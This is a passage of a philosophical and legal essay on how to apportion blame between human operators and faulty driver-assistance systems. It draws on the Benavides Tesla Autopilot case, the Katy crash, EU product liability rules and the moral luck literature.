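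The jury assigned McGee, who acted closest in time to the crash, twice Tesla's share of responsibility, but juries do not have to explain their percentages. The jurors may have given McGee more because he was the last person who could have prevented the crash, because he was speeding and not looking, or because he had ignored so many warnings. The verdict is good evidence that they did not think his lapse cancelled Tesla's responsibility, but much weaker evidence of what they thought about closeness in time.

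In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) again argued that McGee was the sole cause and that, even if he was not, his share should be "much closer to 100% than 67%". It put more weight on the last few seconds than before. The car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel throughout the final 20 seconds, and he had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator. Tesla therefore argued that "the car wasn't driving itself".

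This is a serious answer to the claim that the car should have braked, because a driver who presses the accelerator is telling the car to go. Tesla added that its emergency braking, like that of other makers at the time, was designed only for vehicles ahead in the same lane. But McGee's pressing the accelerator doesn't answer the complaint that Tesla should not have let him use Autopilot on that road, or should have locked him out for longer. Those alleged failures came earlier and, according to the victims, help explain why he felt safe enough to look down.

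McGee's hands on the wheel are also poor evidence that he was paying attention, since he was looking at the floor. Tesla said the victims could only speculate that a driver-facing camera would have changed what he did. That may be true of this crash, but part of the victims' case was that Tesla should not have relied on checking for hands on the wheel.

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), she said the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. The order adds little independent support to the ruling of June 2025, because the same judge made both and because, after a trial, a judge has to respect any verdict that the evidence can reasonably support.

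#### The arguments on appeal

Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber wrote with three other industry groups, supports Tesla. It argues that manufacturers don't have to make foolproof products, and that a driver who is steering and accelerating would not expect the car to take back control. It also says that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and warns that verdicts like this one will discourage companies from adding safety features.

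The Chamber is right that a manufacturer need not prevent every misuse, and Bloom said much the same in 2025. But under one of the two tests that Florida courts use, a product must be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. So the argument is about how much foreseeable misuse Tesla had to design for. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* calls this an old question in product liability law. It would arise even without the doctrine of intervening acts.

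The victims can rely on the jury's finding that the defect was a legal cause, and on the evidence that Autopilot encouraged the inattention that Tesla blames. Their lawyer Adam Boumel said after the February order that Tesla had put Autopilot on the road "before it was ready and before it was safe". Tesla's best answer is probably that the victims never showed that a better design would have changed what McGee did. If the court accepts that, Tesla will win because the alleged defect made no difference, and it won't need to decide whether McGee's lapse cut off Tesla's responsibility.

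The appeal also concerns the $200 million in punitive damages that the jury awarded against Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law group that supports free enterprise, argues that a court should not punish a manufacturer when someone else is mostly at fault. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, wants the court to throw out the whole judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

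The Foundation uses the nearer person's fault to argue against punishment, even when that fault does not prevent liability. The jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver, but that is weak support for the argument. Punishment should depend on how badly Tesla behaved, and a company that behaved appallingly could still get the smaller share if the driver behaved even worse. The Foundation's stronger argument is that the jury decided this case under strict liability, which does not require fault. A defective product is therefore not enough to justify punishing its maker, and Florida law requires clear and convincing evidence of much worse conduct.

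### Who pays when the defect and the operator both contributed?

Once a court decides that the operator's lapse did not break the chain of causation, it must still decide how much the manufacturer owes. In Florida, each party generally pays only its own share. The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's 33 per cent came to about $43 million, before punitive damages. The victims had settled separately with McGee.

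The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive has a different rule. It covers software as well as physical goods, and it will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 13, when a defect and a third party's act or omission both contributed to the harm, a court may not reduce the manufacturer's liability on account of the third party. The victim can recover the whole loss from the manufacturer, who can recover some of it from the third party if national law allows. The 1985 directive had the same rule but did not expressly cover software.

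The table applies each approach to the losses in *Benavides*, leaving out punitive damages.

| Effect of the driver's lapse | Compensation owed by the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| It breaks the chain, as Tesla argued | Nothing |
| It reduces the manufacturer's share, as in Florida | About $43 million |
| It makes no difference to the victims' claim, as under the EU directive | About $129 million |

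A European court would probably have valued the losses much lower, but the division would work the same way. The EU rule protects victims when an operator has no money, but it can seem harsh on a manufacturer responsible for only a small part of what went wrong.

Article 13 applies only when the defect and the third party both caused the harm, so a manufacturer can still argue that the third party's intervening act was the only cause. But the directive's preamble suggests that a manufacturer can remain liable even when the third party does wrong deliberately. If a hacker causes harm by exploiting a security flaw that makes a product defective, the manufacturer remains fully liable. The hacker's act is free, deliberate and informed, but good security is meant to prevent such acts, just as the decorator's lock was meant to keep out thieves.

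When the operator is the one hurt, however, the directive allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the operator's own fault contributed. If Ana had carelessly engaged the system in heavy rain and the faulty update had made the car swerve into a cyclist, the cyclist could recover the whole loss from the manufacturer, but Ana might recover only part of her own.

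## What is the best case for blaming the nearest person?

The legal rules do not settle whether the nearest person deserves more moral blame, because courts also have to consider compensation and proof. The serious arguments for greater blame mostly rely on something that often accompanies closeness, such as the power to prevent the harm. But one, from the legal philosopher Michael Moore, treats closeness in causal steps as important in itself.

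### The last chance to prevent the harm

Many people may contribute to a crash, but in the last few seconds usually only one of them can still stop it. A designer's mistake can sit in a car for months without hurting anyone, and somebody may catch it in that time, but if the last person fails, nobody is left to put things right. The last person can also often see the cyclist in danger, whereas the designer could only imagine cyclists in general. Tesla relied on this argument in *Benavides*, and the old rule of the last clear chance rested on it too.

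The argument also gives investigators a sensible place to start. A court that works back from the injury, as in Abrams's account, can stop once responsibility is "absorbed", so it may not need to look past the nearest person. But closeness is only a reason to consider that person first, and whether they absorb the responsibility depends on what they did and could have done.

Being closer in time to a harm also does not give a person more power to prevent it. A driver who gets control back a fifth of a second before a crash has less chance of preventing it than one who gets control back ten seconds before. Others may have had a much better chance, as Uber did in the months before the Tempe crash.

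A company can also design its system to return control whenever it cannot handle a situation, which makes a user the last person to act in nearly every accident. It would be perverse if the company could shift more of the blame to users by returning control later.

Even when the last person carelessly missed a good chance to prevent the harm, blaming them does not excuse anyone else. The legal philosopher John Gardner, writing for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that one person's causal contribution does not shrink because someone else also contributed. If a man hires a gunman to shoot his enemy, the gunman contributes just as much to the death as he would have if nobody had hired him. Gardner explains that lawyers tend to overlook this because damages are a fixed sum, so the more one defendant pays, the less another has to. That can make accusing someone else seem like a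 good defence.

### Accepting the job of watching

A driver who engages a Level 2 system takes on the job of watching the road, and other people's safety depends on the driver doing it. Supporters of blaming the operator can say that this responsibility separates an operator from someone who merely happened to be nearby. The operator agreed to be the safeguard, often in return for wages or convenience, and should not complain about being treated as one.

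Similarly, Gardner explains that the law sometimes makes people answer for an animal or machine they own, control or supervise, even if they did nothing to cause the harm. Lawyers say such a person bears the risk, and has "assumed" it if they took it on voluntarily. On this view, Ana might have to answer for her car's swerve even though she wasn't careless, because she chose to have the car drive for her.

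This is a good argument for expecting more of operators than of bystanders, but it depends on the person's job, not on closeness. A front-seat passenger is as near to a crash as the driver but has no duty to watch the road. Waymo's assistant in Michigan had a duty to answer correctly about a school bus in Texas. The engineers who shipped the faulty update had also accepted the job of finding such faults before the software reached anyone's car.

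Bearing a risk is also only a kind of liability, so we need to know that operators did the job badly before we blame them.

Blame also depends on whether anyone could have done the job well. If Bainbridge was right about how quickly attention fails, an operator who promises to watch a quiet display for a whole shift has promised something impossible, and an employer who asks for the promise should know that. The promise still obliges the operator to do what they can, which at least includes leaving the phone in a bag and telling a supervisor when their attention is going.

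### Giving operators a reason to take care

People blame each other partly to influence what happens next. Outsiders can easily identify the operator, but they can rarely tell which of a company's employees approved a bad decision, and criticism of "the system" may not trouble anyone in particular. A test driver who reads that another driver was convicted after watching television at the wheel has a reason to put the phone away that same day. Someone who cares mainly about preventing accidents might therefore blame the operator while admitting that others contributed more.

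Courts have sometimes adopted rules of nearness for practical reasons. Under the old "last wrongdoer" rule, if several attackers acting separately mortally wounded someone one after another, only the last could be the legal cause of the death. Moore's own entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a rule of policy, not an attempt to say who really caused the death. He says the same of New York's first-building rule for spreading fires, which limited liability to the first building burned and so protected the young railway industry from claims that might have ruined it. The owners of the other buildings bore their own losses, which is a reason to ask who benefits when somebody proposes a rule of nearness for a new technology.

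The legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested that anyone interested in incentives should ask instead who could avoid a kind of accident most cheaply. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that the law should put the cost of such accidents on that party. If everyone could bargain easily, it would matter less where the law put the cost, because people could pay each other to take precautions. But a cyclist cannot negotiate with every driver and manufacturer whose car might swerve, so the law has to choose who bears the cost.

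Suppose, to use invented figures, that the faulty update reaches 10,000 cars. The manufacturer could find the fault with £200,000 of extra testing. The drivers could find it only if each of them spent five minutes a day, 300 days a year, on checks. That comes to

10,000 × 5 × 300 = 15 million minutes, or 250,000 hours

and at £10 an hour the drivers' time would be worth £2.5 million. Even if both precautions worked equally well, the manufacturer's would cost less than a tenth as much. Making drivers pay for these accidents would encourage the wrong people to take precautions.

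The answer may be different for other accidents. A driver can easily put down a phone, so the driver seems to be the best person to prevent a crash caused by texting. But if many drivers won't reliably put their phones down, a camera that detects when they look away might prevent more crashes for the money. We would have to compare the costs and results of each approach, and the number of seconds between the driver's last act and the crash would not help us do that.

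Calabresi's question is also about who should pay, and the party who can prevent an accident most cheaply may have done nothing wrong. Similarly, the argument from incentives, taken alone, could justify blaming an operator known to be innocent if that frightened other operators into being careful, which most people would call scapegoating. Blaming the innocent would often be ineffective too, because blame can encourage only precautions that people know about and can take. Other drivers would learn nothing from seeing Ana blamed, except perhaps not to use the system at all. Operators who expect to be blamed whatever they do also have a reason to keep quiet about near misses that the manufacturer might have learned from.

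### Does causation fade along a chain?

In *Causation and Responsibility* (2009), Moore argues that causation comes in degrees and gets weaker as it passes from one event to the next. His example is Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon. If Caesar had not crossed, history might have gone so differently that a modern business would never have lost money when someone revealed its trade secrets. The crossing may then be a but-for cause of the loss, but one so weak that we can ignore it. The person who revealed the secrets is a much stronger cause.

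Beebee (2013), in *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation*, quotes Moore's proposal that the strength of causation falls in proportion to the number of events it passes through. If blame depends partly on how much harm a person caused, someone who acted one step before a harm deserves more blame than someone equally at fault who acted twenty steps before. Moore thinks that a person who lures a victim into an alley is usually less of a cause of the death than the person who shoots, and that this is a real fact about causation that the law should respect.

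On this view, closeness in time and space matters only as a rough guide to the number of events. Moore's entry mentions two standard examples that show why. Someone in California can kill a person on the other side of the country by posting poisoned sweets, and a buried bomb can injure someone many years later. Neither the distance nor the delay seems to make the poisoner or the bomber a weaker cause. The faulty update is much like the bomb, since it did nothing until the car met the road markings.

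#### Beebee's objections

Beebee doubts that common sense supports Moore. People talk about the effects of the Industrial Revolution on life today, and nobody objects that too much has happened since. She also argues that nobody can count events as Moore needs to, for much the same reason the court gave in *Harrison v. Berkley*. We can divide a wedding into hymns, the hymns into verses, and the verses into words. Unless there is some natural point at which to stop dividing, there are infinitely many events between any cause and its effect, so their number cannot measure anything.

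Beebee's other objection is that no measure of remoteness could make causation fade within an hour in one case and last for 170 years in another. In Moore's example, a streetcar driver speeds early in a journey and therefore arrives just in time for a falling tree to injure a passenger. Moore thinks the speeding is too remote from the injury to count. But a tribunal in New Zealand hears Maori claims about the effects of government policies going back to 1840. Moore could reply that some of these legal judgements are wrong, since he is willing to revise the law elsewhere, but he would have to revise a great deal of it.

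But Moore does not need a measure for every purpose. The shooting comes between the lure and the death, so there must be fewer events between the shooting and the death than between the lure and the death, however we count them. Beebee accepts that we could order the two acts this way if causation does fade. That ordering is enough to support the limited claim that the nearest person is more of a cause than someone who brought about the harm through that person's act.

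The claim does not cover Ana and the engineers, because neither acted through the other. It does not cover Ana and Ben either, because they belong to different chains of events, and comparing those requires the measure that Beebee thinks is impossible. We could count a single step from each handoff to each swerve, or we could count the three hours of bends and lane changes in Ben's chain.

#### Another way to measure a cause

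Gardner describes a different measure, based on work by the philosopher David Lewis. One cause of an event is larger than another if a smaller change to it would have made a bigger difference to the event. If Ana had pressed the button ten seconds later, she would have steered past the road markings herself, and her car would not have swerved there. If Ben had pressed it ten seconds later, his car would still have swerved three hours afterwards. By this measure, Ana's handoff was the larger cause, entirely because of its timing.

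This may be the best argument that her 8 seconds matter in themselves, but it shows only that she was more of a cause, not that she was more to blame. She had no reason to wait another ten seconds before pressing the button, and taking another road would have avoided the crash just as easily. Moore thinks punishment should go to people who *culpably* cause harm. If blame depends on both fault and causal contribution, people with no fault deserve no blame, however much they contributed to the harm.

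If both drivers had been equally careless, a supporter of this measure could consistently blame Ana more. Courts do not usually do this. According to Gardner, the common law has traditionally used degrees of causation only to set a threshold. Once a person's contribution is substantial, they are fully responsible, and its exact size normally doesn't matter. Fading causation could then excuse people very far from a harm, but it would not add to the blame of whoever was nearest.

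### Does distance in space matter?

Philosophers have argued about distance mainly when discussing the duty to help strangers. Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that if we ought to save a child drowning in front of us, we ought equally to save a child dying of hunger thousands of miles away. Being near someone may make it easier to see what they need and provide it, but Singer thought distance made no other moral difference.

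Frances Kamm objected that Singer's two children differ in many ways besides distance, so she compared cases that differ in little except distance. In one, you walk past a pond where a child is drowning, and you can save the child by putting money into a machine that operates a rescue device. In the other, you can use the same kind of machine to save a child who is drowning far away. In both cases, only you can help. Kamm thought the duty to the nearby child was stronger, so distance could matter in itself. Nagel and Waldmann's experiments count somewhat against her view, though a survey can't settle what we owe to strangers.

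Even if Kamm is right, her conclusion applies to few handoffs. She and Singer disagree about how much we owe to people whose danger we did not cause, but an operator who engages a faulty system has helped cause the danger. Posting poisoned sweets to someone is no less wrong than handing them over in person. Kamm's view might matter more for someone who did not help create a danger but could end it, such as a passer-by who sees a driverless car about to roll into a crowd and could reach its emergency switch. An operator's job already gives them a duty to act, whether they are in the car or in another state. We can't conclude anything about closeness in time from either philosopher's argument.

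### A short gap as evidence of a careless handoff

The most persuasive argument for paying attention to time is that a careless handoff is more likely to go wrong quickly than a careful one. When a system fails moments after a person hands over control, the short gap is therefore a reason to suspect carelessness. A driver, for example, may have engaged the system on the wrong kind of road or ignored a warning light.

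Some invented numbers show how strong the suspicion can be. Suppose 20 per cent of handoffs are careless. Careless handoffs fail within a minute 10 per cent of the time, and careful ones 1 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 handoffs, we would expect the following.

| | Careless | Careful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoffs | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Failures within a minute | 20 | 8 | 28 |

Of the 28 early failures, 20 followed a careless handoff, so the chance that any one of them did is

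20 ÷ 28 ≈ 71 per cent.

Before the failure, we would have put the chance of carelessness at 20 per cent. Learning that the system failed within a minute of the handover raises it to about 71 per cent, which is easily enough to justify an investigation.

Now suppose the car's logs prove that the driver made every check and ignored no warning. The handoff was then one of the 800 careful ones, and the failure was one of the 8 that happen to careful people. The chance that the driver was careless falls to zero, whether the system failed after 8 seconds or after 3 hours. The timing mattered only as evidence of how the driver had behaved, so it adds nothing once we know that.

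Closeness in time can therefore be evidence of fault without being a ground for blame. A ground is what makes someone blameworthy, such as skipping a check that they knew they should make. Evidence gives us reason to believe that they skipped it. If we already know whether they made the check, we don't need to infer it from how close in time they were.

#### When the timing still counts

Real logs are seldom conclusive. Suppose 5 per cent of careless drivers tick every box without looking, so their logs look the same as careful drivers' logs. Among the drivers with early failures, 1 of the 20 careless ones and all 8 careful ones would then have perfect logs. A driver with a perfect log and an early failure would therefore have a 1 in 9 chance, or about 11 per cent, of having been careless. Without the early failure, the chance would be only about 1 per cent. So an investigator who doubts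 the logs can reasonably continue to give the timing some weight.

The 71 per cent also depends on how common carelessness is. If only 2 per cent of handoffs were careless and the other figures stayed the same, the chance that a handoff followed by an early failure was careless would be about 17 per cent. People who see a crash soon after a handoff and conclude that the driver must have been careless may be forgetting how many careful drivers there are.

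The gap is evidence of carelessness only if carelessness makes an early failure more likely, as it plausibly does when a driver engages a system in weather it cannot handle. But no check by a driver would have revealed the hidden fault in Ana's car. Careful and careless drivers would meet the road markings equally often in the first minute, so the chance that a driver was careless would stay at 20 per cent. Because we know why Ana's car swerved, it is not reasonable to suspect her more than Ben, though it would be if we did not know the cause.

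A driver who crashes one second after taking the wheel back from the system probably had too little time to avoid the crash. The short gap is then evidence in the driver's favour, at least if the driver was not already required to be watching. If closeness in time were itself a ground for blame, a short gap should count against the driver both after handing over control and after taking it back.

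Juries could also count the timing twice. If a log proves that a driver skipped a check, the 8-second gap before the crash is no further evidence of whether the driver was careless. It may still help jurors decide whether the missed check caused the crash.

### The accelerator in Katy

A fatal crash in Katy, Texas, shows how data about a person's conduct can matter more than the person's position. On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 went straight through the junction at the end of a residential street and hit a house. Martha Avila, 76, was standing in the front room and died of her injuries. The driver told police that the car had been driving itself.

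According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 miles per hour on a street with a limit of 30. The Associated Press covered the investigation under the headline *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

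Investigators could tell from the pedal data, but not from closeness in time, whether the driver or the software had made the car speed up, since both were in the car until the end. If the data had shown that the software was accelerating and the driver's foot was off the pedal, he would have been just as close to Avila's death. He might still have deserved blame for failing to brake, but the case against him would have been much weaker.

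The data do not establish why the driver pressed the pedal. According to court documents described in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), the pedal went all the way down within six seconds, nobody touched the brake, and the car had no mechanical fault. The driver was delivering food and told investigators that he had "passed out". Tests for a seizure, a stroke and a heart attack were negative, and there was no sign of alcohol or street drugs. Investigators also found that he had searched online for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid".

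Those searches about the car being too timid are consistent with a driver who was impatient with the software and wanted to go faster. They are much weaker evidence that he would deliberately drive at a house at 73 miles per hour. Tesla's head of AI wrote in a post quoted by Transport Topics (2026) that the driver kept the accelerator pressed even after the crash. That is more consistent with a driver who was unconscious, or who panicked and mistook the accelerator for the brake, than with a deliberate burst of speed. The negative tests make some medical explanations less likely, but they don't rule out that he fainted or fell asleep.

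How much blame he deserves depends heavily on which of these explanations is true. A person who deliberately accelerates towards a junction at that speed is reckless. Someone who mistakes one pedal for another has made a terrible error, but perhaps not a wicked one. A person who faints without warning does not control his foot and deserves no blame, while one who falls asleep may be at fault for having driven when tired. The time between pressing the pedal and the crash is the same in every case.

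Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter. He had not entered a plea by mid-July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026), and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

Avila's family has sued both the driver and Tesla, partly on the claim that the system failed to detect the end of the road and stop (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The pedal data are strong evidence that the software did not choose that speed, but they do not settle whether a car with cameras and automatic braking should obey a driver who demands full power while heading towards the wall of a house. Drivers may need to override the software to escape a danger it has missed. Whether Tesla struck the right balance depends on decisions its engineers made long before the driver pressed the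 accelerator.

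## Is it fair for blame to depend on when the failure happens?

If the driver in Katy fainted without warning, it was bad luck that he did so on a street that ended at a house. Ana was unlucky too, since she couldn't control when her car would reach the road markings. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether luck can make one person more blameworthy than another, and we can apply their answers to the timing of a failure.

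### Williams, Nagel and the lorry driver

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "moral luck" in a 1976 paper, and later wrote that he had expected it to sound like a contradiction. It sounds like one because most people accept what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle, that we can judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on things they control. If a woman steps on your toes, you will probably stop blaming her when you learn that someone pushed her. The principle implies that two people don't deserve different judgements if they differ only in things that neither controls. If a dog runs in front of only one of two equally careful drivers, we are reluctant to blame that driver more than the other.

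Thomas Nagel, in *Moral Luck* (1979), a revised version of his reply to Williams, argued that we break this principle all the time. Suppose a lorry driver neglects to have his brakes checked, and this contributes to the death of a child who runs into the road. He will blame himself for the death, but he would have blamed himself only slightly for the same neglect if no child had appeared. The law punishes attempted murder less than murder, even if the victim survived only because a bird flew into the path of the bullet. Nagel did not think we could simply give up either the principle or these judgements, and he concluded that "in a sense the problem has no solution".

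Williams's lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels a kind of distress that an onlooker would not, which Williams called agent-regret. Nagel agreed that such a driver would feel terrible, but did not count this as bad moral luck because he thought the driver had nothing to reproach himself for. Ana, who made every check, is like Williams's driver. Nagel's problem would arise for her only if she had done something wrong.

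### Which kind of luck is timing?

A third operator helps separate the kinds of luck that Nagel described. Carla works for a company that runs the same model of car, with the same faulty update. She makes the same checks as Ana and Ben, hands over control and supervises the system for a whole shift without trouble. She switches it off and gives the seat to a colleague, who switches it on again. A minute after Carla's shift ends, the car reaches the road markings, swerves and injures someone.

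Nagel's first kind of luck is luck in how things turn out. Ana and Ben differed in this kind of luck, because they did the same thing with different results. Carla was lucky in this way too, since her handoff hurt no one. Another kind is luck in circumstances, meaning the situations a person has to face. Carla's shift ended just before the swerve, and her colleague was in the seat when it happened.

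Luck in constitution covers temperament and abilities that a person did not choose, such as slow reactions. Slow reactions would matter if a quicker driver could have corrected the swerve, but nobody had the chance to correct it. Nagel's last kind is luck in the earlier events that determine what a person chooses. This is the problem of free will, and it gives no reason to treat one of these operators differently from another.

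### The argument against counting the timing

The case against blaming Ana more than Ben is short enough to set out in steps.

1. If two people differ only in things outside their control, neither deserves more blame than the other.
2. Ana and Ben differ only in how long after the handoff the fault struck.
3. Neither of them controlled how long that was.
4. So Ana does not deserve more blame than Ben.

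The argument is the same whether the interval is 8 seconds or 3 hours. If the first premise is true, timing outside a person's control can never change what that person deserves.

The second premise is true by stipulation. The third is true even though Ana chose when to press the button and would have missed the markings if she had pressed it ten seconds later. She didn't know that waiting would make a difference, and Nagel counts ignorance of the circumstances as an ordinary way of lacking control. Similarly, someone who guesses which of two doors hides a prize controls which door they open, but not whether they win.

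Real operators sometimes have some control over when the trouble comes, and the argument does not apply to them. If Carla had felt the car pull to one side and ended her shift early without telling her colleague, she would deserve blame for keeping quiet. A driver who engages the system halfway through a difficult junction deserves blame for choosing that moment if the danger was foreseeable.

### Philosophers who think results matter

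The first premise is the controversial one. Its opponents do not usually claim that luck can make an innocent person blameworthy, so testing their views requires operators who are at fault. Suppose the manufacturer had warned Ana, Ben and Carla not to use the system until it corrected the update, and all three ignored the warning.

Michael Moore, who holds that causation comes in degrees, also thinks that results affect blame. According to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, he points out that we resent people who succeed in causing harm more than people who fail, and that we feel guiltier when we cause harm ourselves. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. He also denies that this makes blame depend on luck in the ordinary sense, since a gunman who hits his target is not "lucky" that no hurricane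 blew the bullet aside.

Hartman (2018), in *Moral luck and the unfairness of morality*, answers the complaint that this would be unfair. He compares a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian, another who swerves in the same way and hits nobody, and a woman who would also have driven home drunk but was called in to work and missed the party. He reports that the most popular view among philosophers is that the two drivers are equally blameworthy and the woman is less so. Hartman argues that fairness cannot justify this view, because luck saved the woman just as it saved the driver who hit nobody. Luck in results may even be easier to avoid, since people can escape the risk of killing someone by not driving drunk, but they often can't choose which situations will test them.

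That argument removes an objection to blaming people for results. Hartman also argues directly in *Accepting Moral Luck* that the driver who kills is more blameworthy. But he defends this only for results that people could have foreseen and had a fair opportunity to avoid, so his argument gives no reason to blame Ana and Ben in the original example.

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman accepts the first premise and offers another explanation of why results seem to matter. He distinguishes what a person is responsible for from how responsible the person is. A driver who kills someone is responsible for a death, but an equally reckless driver who hits nobody deserves the same amount of blame.

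Zimmerman applies this to circumstances too. On his view, someone who would have ignored the warning, but whose car was in the garage that day, is as blameworthy as Ana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection from Nathan Hanna about a man who has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows he would give in if he drove past it, so he takes another route. He would have broken his promise in other circumstances, but he is surely less blameworthy than if he had broken it. Zimmerman might be able to refine his view to allow for this. We can compare Ana and Ben without settling the matter, because both ignored the warning.

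The table applies each view to the three careless operators, leaving aside Moore's views on degrees of causation.

| View | Ana and Ben | Ana and Carla |
|---|---|---|
| Moore and Hartman | Equally blameworthy | Ana is more blameworthy |
| Zimmerman | Equally blameworthy | Equally blameworthy, but only Ana is responsible for an injury |
| Nagel | Equally blameworthy | We blame Ana more, but the Control Principle tells us not to |

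The philosophers disagree about Carla because her handoff injured nobody. That reason doesn't apply to Ana and Ben, whose handoffs ended in equally severe injuries.

### Does luck in results support luck in timing?

Extending Hartman's argument from luck in circumstances and results to luck in timing would not give us a reason to blame Ana more than Ben. It would show at most that doing so is no more unfair than what we already accept. Our reason for letting blame depend on results is that a person has been hurt. But a person hurt after 3 hours is hurt just as badly as one hurt after 8 seconds, so that reason doesn't support blaming Ana more.

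Nagel suggested that our judgements of negligence seem to follow the person's fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. This calculation does not include the interval, so if ignoring the warning scores 3 and the injury scores 10, the result is 30 for both Ana and Ben. In the original example neither was at fault, so the result is 0 for both.

He also noted that people can make judgements based on results before they know the result, which suggests that these judgements are more than passing reactions. Someone who has carelessly left a baby in a running bath knows, while rushing upstairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if it hasn't. Judgements based on timing do not work this way. A driver who had ignored the warning could hardly think, "If this car injures someone in the first minute I'll have done something awful, but if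 it injures someone this afternoon I'll merely have been careless."

The best reply would use Moore's method and argue that if people resent Ana more than Ben, perhaps that is because she is more blameworthy. But nobody has shown that people do resent her more. If they do, a simpler explanation is that they mistakenly think she had more foresight and control than Ben. Experiments suggest that people often infer both from closeness.

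A supporter might also appeal to the measure by which Ana's handoff was a larger cause than Ben's. A 2024 argument by Matt Talbert, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a reason to doubt that this matters. Suppose two assassins shoot and kill the same victim. Some theories of causation imply that each assassin contributes more to the death if either shot alone would have been fatal than if both were necessary, while others imply that each contributes less. Talbert finds it implausible that we must choose between these theories before we can say how blameworthy the assassins are. It would be just as odd if Ana's blame depended on which measure of a cause is correct.

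### How a bad outcome changes what people think of the risk

Moore's argument from resentment and guilt is weaker if those reactions rest partly on a mistake. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, looked for such a mistake in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In their main story, Ms Russel owns a strawberry farm and houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. This year she thinks there will be no flood, and spends the money for flood protection on the workers' kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other an unexpected storm floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

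When each participant read only one version, those who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely. They also considered Ms Russel more negligent and more blameworthy, although she had made the same decision on the same information. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think that whatever happened was always likely, seems to explain most of the extra blame. Once the researchers accounted for participants' views of the risk and of her negligence, the outcome had no significant further effect on blame. It still strongly affected how much punishment people thought she deserved.

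To find out whether people would stand by these judgements, the researchers showed 84 other people both versions side by side, with a different farmer in each. About four in five rated the two farmers' negligence the same, and more than 60 per cent blamed them equally. So when people can see that only the outcome differs, most seem to think it should not affect blame.

The researchers also tried three ways of reducing the bias in people who learned of only one outcome. The table gives the difference between the ratings for a flood and for no flood, in standard deviations.

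| How participants read the flood story | Difference in blame | Difference in punishment |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome only | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Both farmers side by side | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Estimated the risk before learning the outcome | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Read both possible endings, then learned which happened | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| An expert put the risk at 5 per cent | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Estimating the risk in advance did not reliably reduce the difference in blame. Considering both endings reduced it more than the table suggests, because the difference was 0.94 in that experiment's comparison group. Participants given the expert's figure no longer rated probability or negligence significantly differently after a flood. Correcting their view of the risk largely corrected their view of the negligence, which is good evidence that people see more negligence after a bad outcome because they overestimate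 the risk. A second story, about a man who speeds through a junction while testing a repaired car, gave broadly similar results.

Some of the difference in blame remained even with the expert's help. Over half of the participants still put the risk above 5 per cent, so the correction was incomplete, but some people may also think the outcome itself matters. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude there is no real puzzle about moral luck, because most people don't blame the unlucky person more when they compare the two cases directly. This goes too far, since about a quarter of participants across the two stories did blame the unlucky person more, and a majority can be wrong about what people deserve. The results still weaken Moore's argument, because much of the extra blame he wants to explain seems to come from a mistake about probability.

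The experiments varied whether harm happened, not when, so they can't tell us whether people would judge Ana more harshly than Ben. Hindsight could make both drivers look careless, since both crashes happened. But a failure after 8 seconds might make the danger look especially obvious. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a car has a 1 in 100,000 chance of meeting the road markings in any given minute. Over a three-hour journey, the chance is about

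180 ÷ 100,000 = 0.18 per cent

or 1 in 556. If Ana and Ben both planned to use the system for three hours, they took exactly this risk when they pressed the button. Ana's crash came sooner only because the markings were nearer. A jury that heard this from an expert might be less likely to think she should have seen the crash coming.

### Regret, apology and blame

Someone who thinks Ana deserves no blame can still expect her to care about the injury in a special way. Williams wrote that even when the lorry driver is not at fault, there is "something special about his relation to this happening". Only the driver can regret having killed the child, rather than just regret that the child died, and he may want to make amends by compensating the family. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, describes this regret as distress about the bad consequences of acts we are causally but not morally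 responsible for.

Ana might feel agent-regret more sharply than Ben. The central thought in agent-regret is that it would have been much better to have acted otherwise, and Ana can easily imagine waiting ten seconds before pressing the button. Ben has three hours of driving to look back on, and no single moment stands out. Ana's stronger regret would be understandable, but it would not show that she had acted worse. Nagel made the related point against Williams that people's deepest feelings about how a decision turned out need not be moral.

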